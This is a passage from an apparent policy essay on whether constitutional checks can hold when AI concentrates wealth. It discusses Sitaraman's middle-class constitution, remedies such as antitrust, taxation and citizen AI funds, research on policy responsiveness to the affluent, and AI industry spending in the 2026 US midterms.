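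One reply is that parties are rarely as united as the objection suggests. In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) studied the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump, along with attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security. He concluded that how well Congress can resist a president depends heavily on disagreement within parties, as well as on whether one party controls both branches. But a president can reduce such disagreement by driving critics out of his party.

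Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) found that a legislature's capacity to make policy affects how well the separation of powers works. A committee with no technical staff would struggle to challenge an agency's claims about its AI, even if every member wanted to.

The most promising reply is to accept that parties are the real rivals and give powers directly to the opposition. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can require it to set up a committee of inquiry, so the governing parties alone cannot block one. Forethought's proposal to share information with all major parties follows the same logic. A country could combine the two by letting a quarter of its legislators order an audit of any AI system the government uses.

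Levinson and Pildes's argument gives little support for excluding the rich. Citizens chosen by lot for a single year would owe less to a party than elected politicians do, but a lottery open to everyone would have the same benefit.

### Private power outside the constitution

Most constitutional rights in the United States protect people only against the state, so an AI company can cut off a newspaper's access to its services without violating the Constitution, even though the government cannot silence that newspaper.

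One exception dates from 1946, when the Supreme Court applied the right to free speech in an Alabama town owned entirely by a shipbuilding company. A lawyer might argue that a dominant AI company is like the owner of that town, but the case would be hard to win because later courts have kept the exception narrow.

Governments can widen the gap by buying private systems to do public work. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) note that such systems help allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess the risk that defendants pose. They call these "acts of governance" and object that no clear line of constitutional accountability covers them. They would allow a government to use such a system only if representative institutions had authorised it, and would let local bodies and individuals refuse it in some cases. This would help a person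 whose benefits depended on a company's software, but not the newspaper, because the company in that case was acting for itself.

Defenders of class-neutral checks reply that a constitution doesn't have to bind companies directly, since it creates a legislature that can. Ordinary laws can tax a company, break it up or require it to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, as many countries have required of railways and telephone companies. Some AI statutes already impose narrower duties. A constitution can also go further than the American one, as South Africa's does by applying its bill of rights to private people and companies where the right is suited to binding them.

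This answer is good in principle, but Forethought gives reasons to expect such laws to arrive late. Antitrust cases often last for years, and American law allows a monopoly if the company has done nothing anti-competitive to get or keep it. A law aimed at one company invites a legal challenge. The owner can also hide the extent of her power behind subsidiaries and allies.

The separation of powers makes the delay worse. Supporters of a law usually have to win in both chambers, get the president's signature and then defend the law in court, while the company can block it by winning at any one of these stages. The vetoes that guard against a hasty president therefore also shield a dominant company from the citizens, even if the charge that wealth can unite the branches in its favour is wrong.

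It would help to pass the rules while no company is strong enough to block them. A duty to serve customers on equal terms could take effect automatically once a company reached a certain size. The newspaper could then sue on the day it lost access, without first persuading a legislature to act.

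## The case that equal treatment works only where wealth is widely spread

A legislature can pass rules before any company is strong enough to block them only if the owners of such companies do not already have more power than it does. Ganesh Sitaraman thinks the American Constitution has always relied on similar luck, because its checks work only while wealth is widely spread. In *How the Disappearing Middle Class Threatens Our Democracy* (2017), he calls the collapse of the middle class the greatest threat to American constitutional government, ahead of presidential power and party polarisation. If he is right, advanced AI could disable class-neutral checks by changing who receives the country's income, without anyone breaking a law.

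### A constitution that took equality for granted

Sitaraman's argument has four steps:

1. Older constitutions assumed that rich and poor would fight over the state, and gave each a share of government.
2. The authors of the American Constitution knew these designs and left them out, because they believed their country had neither great fortunes nor mass poverty.
3. Political power follows economic power. As wealth concentrates, the rich stop supporting policies that help everyone and come to think that they alone deserve to govern.
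4. The text then offers no defence. The republic turns slowly into an oligarchy, or an angry public backs a demagogue who becomes a tyrant.

The evidence that the framers assumed equality is surprisingly good. Americans had put class rules into state constitutions only a few years before they left them out of the federal one. During ratification, opponents warned of a new aristocracy and proposed going back to the older class-based designs. Supporters replied that America had no such classes, and their argument won, though Sitaraman grants that it may have been clever campaigning.

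He takes the claim that power follows property from James Harrington, an English political writer. In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), Harrington argued that a country's government comes to match the ownership of its land. If one man held three quarters of the land, he would rule as an absolute monarch. If a nobility held it, the nobles would rule. A republic was possible only if the people held it. Harrington reasoned that soldiers have to eat, so whoever owns the land can keep an army.

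Nobody has settled how widely wealth must be spread for equal treatment to work. Harrington wanted a law to break up large inheritances, with a limit of £2,000 a year in income from land. By his estimate of the country's rents, the land would then always have had at least 5,000 owners. England had about five million people, so his republic could in theory have survived with one landowner for every thousand people. A reviewer of Sitaraman's book in the Catholic magazine America points out that Harrington wanted only relative equality, but even that phrase understates how much inequality his limit allowed.

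The link between wealth and power is also looser than Harrington thought. Markovits, in *Hope and Fear for Democracy in America*, notes that wealth is as unequal in Switzerland and Denmark as in the United States, yet the rich do not dominate Swiss and Danish politics in the same way. Good public pensions give Danes less reason to save, so their private wealth is more unequal than their living standards. This suggests that a republic may tolerate large fortunes if everyone else has a secure income that the rich cannot take away. For most people, that income now comes from work or from taxes on work.

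### Who counted as equal

The equality the framers saw around them was among white men. The federal Constitution set no property test for voters but let the states impose one, and most did. *Ganesh Sitaraman's Idealized American History* (Lyons, 2018) observes that for most of American history the political community left out women, African Americans and Native Americans, who together made up most of the adult population. The western land that was supposed to keep settlers equal was taken from Native Americans through forced treaties, massacres and the destruction of their food supplies, and slaveholders moved onto much of it.

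Lyons also explains the republic's stability differently. Poor white and poor black people had once joined forces against the government of colonial Virginia. He argues that the colonial elite then legalised slavery and built a racial hierarchy partly to keep the two groups apart. On this account, white supremacy explains some of the stability that Sitaraman credits to the middle class.

Sitaraman (2018) accepts these facts in *The Middle-Class Constitution*, his reply to several critics. He says he set out to describe what Americans of the time believed, and that their ideal can still guide reform. This is a fair defence of his history, but it leaves his causal claim open to challenge. If white farmers were equal because they could take other people's land, the founding period is little evidence of whether a country can keep wealth evenly spread among all its adults.

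The mid-twentieth century is better evidence. The Nation's *A Billionaires' Republic*, a review of Sitaraman's book, reports that the top income tax rate exceeded 90% from 1951 to 1963 and that unions were strong. The richest 1% received less than a tenth of national income from the 1950s into the 1980s, but their share later rose to almost a fifth. Even this period had a large exception, because the labour laws of the 1930s left most black workers unprotected.

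### A duty to prevent oligarchy

Sitaraman holds that the Constitution depends on a broad middle class. Forbath and Fishkin, in *Constitutional Political Economy for a Democracy, Not an Oligarchy*, argue that the Constitution also obliges legislators to secure one. They find this idea in American politics from before the founding until the middle of the twentieth century. They say legislators must restrain oligarchy, keep the middle class broad and open, and include people of every race. Their main example is the period after the Civil War, when the Radical Republicans in Congress argued that freed people needed land and schools as well as votes.

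No citizen could sue Congress for neglecting the duty. Forbath and Fishkin do not want judges to enforce it because they think the Supreme Court has usually sided with the wealthy. They want the duty to give legislators their own argument when the Court obstructs them.

An annual tax on AI fortunes shows how this might work. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. If a wealth tax counted as direct, two states with equal populations would owe the same total even if one had all the billionaires, so the other would need an absurdly high rate. Opponents would ask the Court to strike the tax down on this ground. Forbath and Fishkin would have Congress answer that the Constitution also forbids oligarchy, and fight the Court over it in public. The obvious weakness is that the duty to prevent oligarchy depends on the legislators who owe it, so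 it helps only when Congress already wants to act.

### Insurance for the poorest fifth

Khaitan (2019), in *Political insurance for the (relative) poor*, argues for putting protections for the poor into the constitution. He writes about liberal democracies in general and focuses on roughly the poorest fifth of the population, including people who have enough to eat but far less than their compatriots. He calls power "convertible" because someone who has it in business can use it in politics. He describes the poor as "locked out" when the gap between rich and poor grows so wide that they lose any real prospect of influencing the government.

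Khaitan relies on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that everyone should have a fair opportunity to hold office and influence political decisions. A state that denies the poor this opportunity therefore fails by liberalism's own standards, even if it is rich and peaceful. Khaitan proposes two kinds of constitutional protection. The first would keep inequality below a certain level, and the second would stop wealth from turning into political power. Italy's constitution provides an example of the first by requiring a progressive tax system, and a cap on campaign spending would be an example of the second. Neither measure takes a formal right away from the rich alone.

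Critics object that such clauses would constrain elected majorities and be hard to adjust. Khaitan treats this objection as advice on how to draft them. A clause could set a goal and leave the tax rates to parliament, though a vague goal is easier to ignore.

His argument may matter more once AI is advanced. Many writers on inequality worry about stability, and a government that cares only about stability has to share power with groups that could bring it down. If AI let a government ignore strikes and unrest, the government would lose that reason to share power with the poor or the middle class. The argument from legitimacy would be as good as before, but it persuades only people who care about being legitimate.

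### Does inequality matter if everyone gains?

Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who favours strong property rights and light regulation, rejects the whole theory in *Sitaraman's Mistaken Case for the Middle-Class Constitution* (2018). He argues that party divides Americans more than wealth does, and that there are billionaires on both sides. He blames slow growth on regulation, and complains that Sitaraman never defines the middle class whose collapse he fears. He adds that Madison listed "an equal division of property" among the "wicked" projects that a large republic would prevent.

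Epstein also imagines two policies for a society in which one group has an income of 100 and another has 1,000. The first policy raises the poorer group to 110 and cuts the richer to 500. The second raises the poorer group to 150 and the richer to 1,200. He prefers the second because everybody gains.

Most people would probably agree with Epstein, but the example favors his case more than it appears to. The second policy widens the gap from 900 to 1,050, but the rich go from having ten times as much as the poor to eight times as much. If the two groups compete for influence by spending money, the poor are in a stronger position than before. A harder test would raise the poor to 150 and the rich to 12,000. The poor would still be better off, but the rich would have 80 times their income and might be able to change the rules that gave the poor the 150.

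Sitaraman similarly replies that Epstein never engages with economic power as a threat to freedom. He cites research finding that policy follows the wishes of the rich. He also says the founders disagreed among themselves, so his middle-class tradition was one of several. Epstein is right that Madison did not want the government to redistribute property. But Madison also expected plentiful land to keep property fairly evenly spread without the government's help, and his essay offers little guidance for a country where that no longer happens.

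Ilya Somin, another critic whom Sitaraman answers, thinks the size and complexity of government are a greater danger than inequality, because voters cannot control what they do not understand. Sitaraman concedes that complexity makes government easier to capture but denies that a large government has to be complicated. Somin's warning is a good reason to prefer simple remedies. For example, a tax law with 400 exemptions for AI companies would need specialists to administer it, and the companies would employ the best ones.

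### What a fall in labour's share would do

Labour's share is the part of national income that people receive for working. Suppose it is 60%, and the other 40% goes to the owners of capital. Suppose also that the least wealthy 90% of people earn 70% of the wages but only 30% of the returns on capital. They then receive 54% of all income (42% from wages and 12% from capital). If AI cut labour's share to 20% and nothing else changed, their share of all income would fall to 38% (14% from wages and 24% from capital).

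If the economy doubled at the same time, those nine tenths would be about 40% richer, and the top tenth would have 2.7 times its old income. Epstein could call this a success, but Sitaraman would conclude that the constitution had lost its economic foundation, even though most people were happy with the change.

Official figures put labour's share in American business at about 54% in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been above 60% around 2000. Most of the fall came before AI could do much office work, and economists also blame foreign competition, older kinds of automation and the market power of large firms. The figures therefore show that the precondition was already weakening, not that AI has broken it. They may also overstate how well ordinary workers are doing, because labour income includes an AI researcher's pay of several million dollars.

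Markovits thinks a country where wealth is not widely spread can either rebuild its middle class or rewrite its constitution to give the classes separate powers, as McCormick and Harting would. Sitaraman prefers to rebuild the middle class. According to The Nation, his programme includes stronger antitrust law, progressive taxes, higher wages and more spending on education. Trepanier, a political scientist who reviewed his book, agrees that the decline of the middle class is the problem but finds nothing new in his solutions.

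Higher wages and better education help people earn more from their work, but that is of little use if AI means employers no longer need the work. The remaining remedies would then be those that deal with ownership.

### Antitrust, taxes, ownership and shared revenue

Four such remedies differ in what they would spread and in who has to act. The table takes the United States as its example.

| Remedy | What it would spread | Who would have to act |
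|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Control, among more companies | Enforcement agencies and courts under present law; Congress for a new standard |
| Taxes on capital | Income, through public spending | Congress and the president; perhaps a constitutional amendment for a wealth tax |
| Public or citizen ownership | Income, and control if the shares carry votes | Congress in most cases |
| Shared AI revenue | Income, through payments to everyone | Congress, a state legislature, or companies by contract |

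In his January 2025 paper, Carvalho stresses antitrust more than any other remedy. Since the 1970s, American regulators have mainly asked whether a merger would harm consumers, for example by raising prices. Carvalho wants them to return to the older purpose expressed by Senator John Sherman, for whom the 1890 antitrust law is named. Sherman argued that a nation that refused to have a king in politics "should not endure a king over the production" of necessities.

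Competition would help the newspaper in the opening example find another AI supplier, but it would not stop AI from replacing workers. Carvalho also warns against punishing companies merely for succeeding, and expects the AI industry to spend heavily on lobbying against any change.

Taxes on capital deal with income directly, and Krugman gives them much of the credit for containing inequality in the 1950s. But capital can move between countries. If an AI company's subsidiary in Spain earned $10 billion, it might pay $9 billion to a sister company in a tax haven for the use of the software, leaving Spain $1 billion to tax. Carvalho suggests that democracies other than the United States build their own AI systems, partly so that they have something to tax. The United States is better placed to tax AI companies because most of the leading ones and their owners are there.

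*The Digital Gorilla* recommends state-owned infrastructure, which is only one form of public ownership. State ownership would give the government more AI, and so increase the danger from a president who wants sole control.

A fund that held shares for all citizens would avoid some of this danger. In October 2025 Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI in a list of policies that governments might consider if AI disrupted the economy quickly. But owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. When the American government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. A citizens' fund on those terms would make people richer without reducing the power of the company's managers.

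Alaska has shared oil revenue in this way since 1982. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and residents receive a yearly payment from the earnings. The amendment protects the fund but not the payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

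This disappointed Alaskans who had jobs, but a governor who could halve the payments of people with no wages would dominate them in the republican sense, however generous the payments were in a good year. The same problem arises in Harrington's theory, because he wanted citizens to own the land, not merely to receive an allowance from its owners. The remedy closest to his would give each citizen AI shares that carry votes and that no official could take back. Citizens would have to be barred from selling the shares, or the rich would soon buy them up.

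### How one owner can control $300 billion

Breaking up monopolies would not stop one person from controlling many companies in different industries. Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares in one industry. An industry with four equal firms scores 2,500 (4 × 25²). If two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750 (50² + 25² + 25²), which is enough to concern regulators. If the same person buys an AI company, a bank and a newspaper group, the score does not change in any of the three industries.

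Carvalho illustrates the danger with a pyramid of companies. An investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. She has that company buy 51% of each of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and has each of those buy 51% of each of ten more companies worth $1 billion each. She now controls 111 companies with a combined value of $300 billion.

Her claim on their profits is much smaller, because it shrinks at each tier:

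- In the top company, she has 51% of $100 billion, or $51 billion.
- In the second tier, she has 51% of 51%, or 26.0%, which is worth $26.0 billion.
- In the third tier, she has 51% of that again, or 13.3%, which is worth $13.3 billion.

The total is $90.3 billion, or about 30% of the whole. Carvalho describes this as a $90 billion investment, but the investor pays only $51 billion. The top company pays another $51 billion for the second tier, which pays $51 billion for the third. A fourth tier of the same size would bring her another $100 billion of companies at no extra cost to her.

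The example assumes that 51% of the shares gives complete control, that her purchases do not push prices up, and that nobody stops her. It also assumes that each company's value excludes the shares it holds in the tier below, and ignores any money the companies borrow to buy them. If the values include those shares, the $300 billion total counts $102 billion twice. She then controls $198 billion of separate assets, still almost four times the $51 billion she paid, and her claim on them is worth exactly what she paid.

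Carvalho would have regulators map such chains of ownership before they approve a merger. A legislature could also limit the number of tiers in a corporate pyramid. Israel did this in 2013, when a few families controlled much of its economy. It limited pyramids of listed companies to two tiers and gave existing groups several years to comply. The law followed mass protests in 2011 over the cost of living, so it is some evidence that a democracy can act against very rich owners after they have become powerful.

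### Whether anyone could still enact them

Markovits thinks Sitaraman underestimates how serious his own diagnosis is. If wealth has already distorted the political system, that system is unlikely to pass laws that would spread wealth again. Sitaraman calls this a good question and answers with two precedents. Popular movements and sympathetic leaders won the reforms of the Progressive Era, when the United States adopted a federal income tax and the direct election of senators. Later, the Great Depression led to the New Deal.

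The precedents are real, but The Nation notes that both periods of reform grew out of violent struggles in mines and factories. Miners striking in 1902 could leave cities without coal. Workers replaced by AI would still have votes but no work to withhold. Sitaraman's optimism is therefore most convincing for the years before labour's share of income collapses.

Each remedy would become harder to enact after that, though not to the same degree. Agencies could keep bringing antitrust cases under existing law, unless a president told them to stop. New taxes and citizen funds would need a majority in Congress just when the government depended most on the companies it wanted to tax. A new tribunate, or any other change to the Constitution's text, would normally need two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states. If a country put off amending its constitution until it knew whether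 it could restore the precondition, it might be unable to do either.

One answer is to decide in advance. Sitaraman includes this among his design options and names it after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Congress could pass a law now that would tax AI profits and put the proceeds into a citizens' fund only if labour's share stays below 45% for two years. Companies may not fight hard against a tax they never expect to pay. Once the law was in force, the many stages of American lawmaking, which usually help companies block new taxes, would make this one hard to repeal.

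## Whether wealth already gets around class-neutral checks

Any law to restrain AI companies, however early it is proposed, has to pass a legislature that rich people and companies already lobby. If people with ordinary fortunes can get around elections, courts and divided government, people with AI fortunes will probably do so easily, and an office closed to the rich looks much more attractive. If people with ordinary fortunes can't, repairing the existing checks looks better.

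### The same interests in every branch

Andrias (2015), in *Separations of Wealth*, argues that organised wealth has gained influence throughout the federal government, weakening the rivalry between branches that Madison relied on. Party polarisation is the usual explanation for gridlock in Congress and the growing power of presidents, but Andrias also blames concentrated wealth and the decline of the organisations that once opposed it.

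Suppose an AI company wants to avoid a safety law. It can fund senators who will delay the bill, ask the president to threaten a veto, and sue if the bill passes anyway. Even strong rivalry among the Senate, the president and the courts doesn't help the public much if the company needs only one of them to take its side.

Sitaraman similarly argues that if the rich have captured both parties, divided government will restrain a president only where rich Democrats and rich Republicans disagree. He adds that allocating Senate seats by population would not help much if the same small group still dominated policy.

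Andrias doubts that campaign finance rules or friendlier parties would be enough. She wants the law to help ordinary Americans build organisations that can pressure the government directly, a remedy that does not require excluding anyone from office.

### Whose opinions policy follows

The best-known evidence that the rich get their way is Gilens and Page's 2014 study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. It compared public opinion with federal action on 1,779 proposed policy changes, each drawn from a national survey conducted between 1981 and 2002 that asked people whether they were for or against it.

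For every question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile, their stand-in for the economic elite. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side. Each additional group on the same side added less to the score, because going from one supporter to two probably matters more than going from ten to eleven. Finally, they checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

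Each group's wishes predicted policy when considered on their own. But average and affluent citizens often want the same things, so policy might follow average citizens only when the affluent agree with them. To separate the two, Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model. A higher number in the table means a stronger link between a group's support for a policy and whether it was adopted.

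| Group | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with the others included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In this model, the effect of average citizens fell almost to zero, and a change had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many of them wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. Interest groups had a similar effect. A proposal that five groups strongly opposed and none supported had a 16% chance, compared with 47% when groups were strongly in favour.

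The positions of interest groups had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted, and those of business groups had a slightly negative correlation.

Gilens and Page claimed that average citizens have little or no *independent* influence. On this account, average citizens may still get much of what they want, but they get it because richer people want it too. Many newspapers went further and reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

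### Does the result hold up?

It is hard to tell from the study whether average or affluent citizens have more influence over policy, because the correlation between their opinions was 0.78 even after a correction for survey error (1 would mean that they moved in perfect step).

Bashir (2015) tested how much this mattered using artificial data with the same correlation. He set each group's true influence and checked whether a similar method could recover it. The method often failed. When he set the influence of average citizens at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was practically zero in over 20% of trials. The problem disappeared when he lowered the correlation.

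The simulation shows that this method could easily miss average citizens' influence, but not that they have any. Bashir also points out that the model explained 7.4% of the variation in outcomes, which is very little if the affluent and interest groups dominate policy.

He then looked at the cases in which average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides, which were only 185 of the 1,779. Average citizens got the outcome they preferred in 47% of those 185. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found much the same in this data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). The middle and the rich agreed on about nine proposals in ten, and the rich won about 53% of the disagreements. The poor did worse than either group, though they sometimes won.

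The 53–47 split may understate the advantage of the affluent somewhat. Governments adopted only a third of all the proposals, so anyone who opposes change starts with better odds, and Bashir notes that average citizens were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo when the two disagreed. If average citizens opposed the change in 60 disagreements out of 100, and a third of proposals passed no matter who supported them, average citizens would win 40 of those 60 and about 13 of the other 40, or 53 in total. Winning only 47 would then mean they were at a disadvantage, though not an overwhelming one.

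"The affluent" in this study are not very rich, which is the larger problem for anyone worried about AI. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which two experienced nurses could earn together. Gilens and Page argue that their figures therefore understate the power of the truly wealthy. They cite another survey in which the top 2% of earners agreed much more closely with the top 10% than with the average respondent. Their argument is plausible, but the survey had only 13 policy questions, and we can't infer from shared opinions how much more power the top 2% have. Neither side in this dispute measured the influence of someone who owns a dominant company.

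The surveys also end in 2002, eight years before the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on independent election campaigning. They cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, so if a company obtains an obscure exemption from an audit rule, its success will probably not appear in the data.

### Evidence from other countries

Research outside the United States also tends to find an advantage for richer citizens, but its size is disputed. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed this literature in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021) and found that estimates of the gap depended heavily on the statistical model. Bashir's simulation gives reason to expect this, since the groups' opinions overlap in other countries too. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, a later study of about 30 European countries, Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell found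 a small advantage for richer citizens.

German parties receive a lot of public money and depend less on private donors than American parties do. *Not just money*, a study by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, nevertheless found that German policy followed the opinions of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer citizens. If this is right, strict limits on donations would remove only part of the advantage. Richer people are also more likely to vote and to share a background with the politicians who represent them.

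These studies offer some evidence that people with high incomes have somewhat more influence than others, in countries with very different rules on political money. They give little support to the claim that ordinary citizens have no influence.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 are a more direct test, because AI companies and their investors spent heavily on them. Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

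Leading the Future, the first large AI network, wanted light federal regulation. Its backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A rival network, Public First, wanted stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

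According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

The first record looks much better than the second, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how misleading such records can be, using figures from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI industry copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor who backs favourites can claim a high success rate without changing any result, though the winners may still be grateful for the money.

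The two AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. His opponents could present his defeat as a warning to other legislators, but he lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future.

The victory also had costs. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman abandoned a plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million.

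By the general election, both networks had become cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and suggests they had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite AI money spent on her behalf. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts that spending at nearly $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report $4.8 million.

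Elon Musk, who owns an AI company among others, spent far more than either network. By December he had given $486 million to candidates and committees, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Only two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. At least $215 million of his money supported Ken Paxton, who got just under 43% of the vote for a Senate seat in Texas. Paxton's opponent used the donations against him.

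These defeats do not show that money doesn't matter. Voters were unhappy about the economy and the president, and Democrats won large majorities in both chambers. Some of the losing candidates might have done worse without Musk. Donors also put money into races they fear losing, so looking only at expensive defeats can make money seem less effective than it is, while looking only at safe seats makes it seem more effective.

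But the results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that wealth controls elections. The richest man in the world wanted a Republican Congress and did not get one. Even candidates who won with AI money did not always do what the donors wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

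### Companies on opposite sides

The fight over Bores fits Madison's expectation that property owners with different interests would form rival factions. If every AI company had backed Leading the Future, candidates who wanted strict regulation might have had almost no money behind them. Instead, they had the support of a network that outspent Leading the Future. Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, won a seat in Congress with that network's support.

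This supports Madison only partly, because the rivals agreed on some things. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, with most of their money coming from the technology industry. A candidate who wanted to break up AI companies, or put most of their shares into a citizens' fund, could not expect much help from either. A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as made up of workers and activists. White reports that it spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina whom Leading the Future had earlier supported. This is about 1% of what each big network spent.

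Competition among the rich therefore helps the public most on questions that divide the rich. The two networks could disagree about safety rules, but both depended on people with large stakes in the industry, who have a common interest in keeping their shares. Sitaraman's point about the two parties also applies to companies.

### Bills passed and bills blocked

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) notes that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. This benefits opponents of regulation without their having to win many elections. As a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, a federal AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, on top of passing the usual stages of lawmaking. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats.

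But inertia has also worked against the industry. While Congress did nothing, states wrote their own rules, which many technology companies wanted a federal law to override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing and later asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

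Opponents of state laws did better when other parts of government took their side. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI then both sued over Colorado's AI law. The state replaced the law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

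The White House wrote to the leader of Utah's state senate that a Republican's AI safety bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to introduce the bill again.

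Colorado fits Andrias's theory best, because a company and a federal department challenged the same law and the state gave way without a court judgment. But the case is weak evidence that the company controlled the department. The president had his own reasons to want a single national rule, including competition with China, and might have sued without any encouragement. In the Senate vote and in Connecticut, officials refused to do what much of the industry wanted.

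The elections then changed who held power. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The leading House bill on AI originally barred states from adding certain duties for developers, but in November one of its sponsors published a new outline that would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming Democratic chairs promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. Promising investigations is easier than passing laws, but companies that controlled Congress would not expect to face either.

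### Influence is not control

None of this evidence shows that by the end of 2026 the wealthy controlled American government in a way others could no longer contest or reverse. They had influence, especially in blocking policies, but voters could still remove politicians who sided with them.

However, averages cannot rule out control. Suppose an AI company loses on 95 policies out of 100 but wins on the five that decide who may inspect its models. A study like Gilens and Page's would find that the company had little influence. Past results can also miss rapid growth in influence. The two AI networks together spent about $117 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the industry could easily spend many times more. Musk's losses suggest that more advertising would not always work, though very persuasive AI might.

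The evidence therefore does not show that ordinary wealth has already defeated class-neutral checks, but neither does it show that those checks will keep holding because they held in 2026. Voters knew that AI companies were spending money against regulation and could punish candidates for it. They would find it much harder to punish influence they could not see.

### Would excluding the rich close these routes?

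McCormick's tribunes would not need campaign money, so super PACs could not help or threaten them as they did Bores. But this protection comes from the lottery, so tribunes would have it even if the draw included the rich.

The exclusion rule would not stop lawsuits or pressure from the White House either. A state would still have to decide whether to defend its AI law in court against a company and the Justice Department. Any reform must also overcome what Sitaraman calls a "hydraulic" problem, in which political money blocked in one channel tends to move into another.

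Companies can also influence officials without spending money. *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* (Kenworthy, 2026) quotes the political scientist Charles Lindblom on why officials in a market economy favour business. Lindblom argues that an official who depends on companies for jobs and investment "does not have to be bribed". A tribune on a modest salary might worry about a data centre closing in her town as much as a rich senator would, and perhaps more if a relative worked there.

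Exclusion would most clearly affect which opinions the members hold. The German research suggests that government may favour the affluent partly because its members are affluent themselves. If so, a body of people on ordinary incomes should make somewhat different choices. Judging by the 185 disagreements, the difference would often be small, since average and affluent Americans agreed on most proposals. It could be larger on taxes or the ownership of AI companies, where their interests differ more.

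A tribunate's powers may matter more here than its membership. The industry has gained most when Congress did not pass laws, and a veto cannot make Congress pass one. McCormick's tribunes could do more with their annual referendum, because it would let a worried public vote on an AI bill that had stalled in the Senate. A tribunate open to everyone could call the same referendum.

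## What makes the powerful obey when AI can replace officials and soldiers

Suppose voters pass the stalled AI bill in a referendum and the president tells his officials to ignore it. The tribunes can begin an impeachment, a court can rule against him, and Congress can refuse him money. No matter who sits in these bodies, their decisions take effect only if clerks, police officers and soldiers follow the law when the president orders them not to.

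Constitutions often fail to make the powerful obey. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimated that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. They argue that a democracy survives only if everyone able to disrupt it, such as a president who has lost an election, has good reasons not to. Economists call such an arrangement self-enforcing. The state can enforce a shopkeeper's contract with a supplier, but there is no higher state to enforce a constitution against the people who run the government.

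### When groups can resist together

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. Put simply, a ruler respects a limit when

q × L > G

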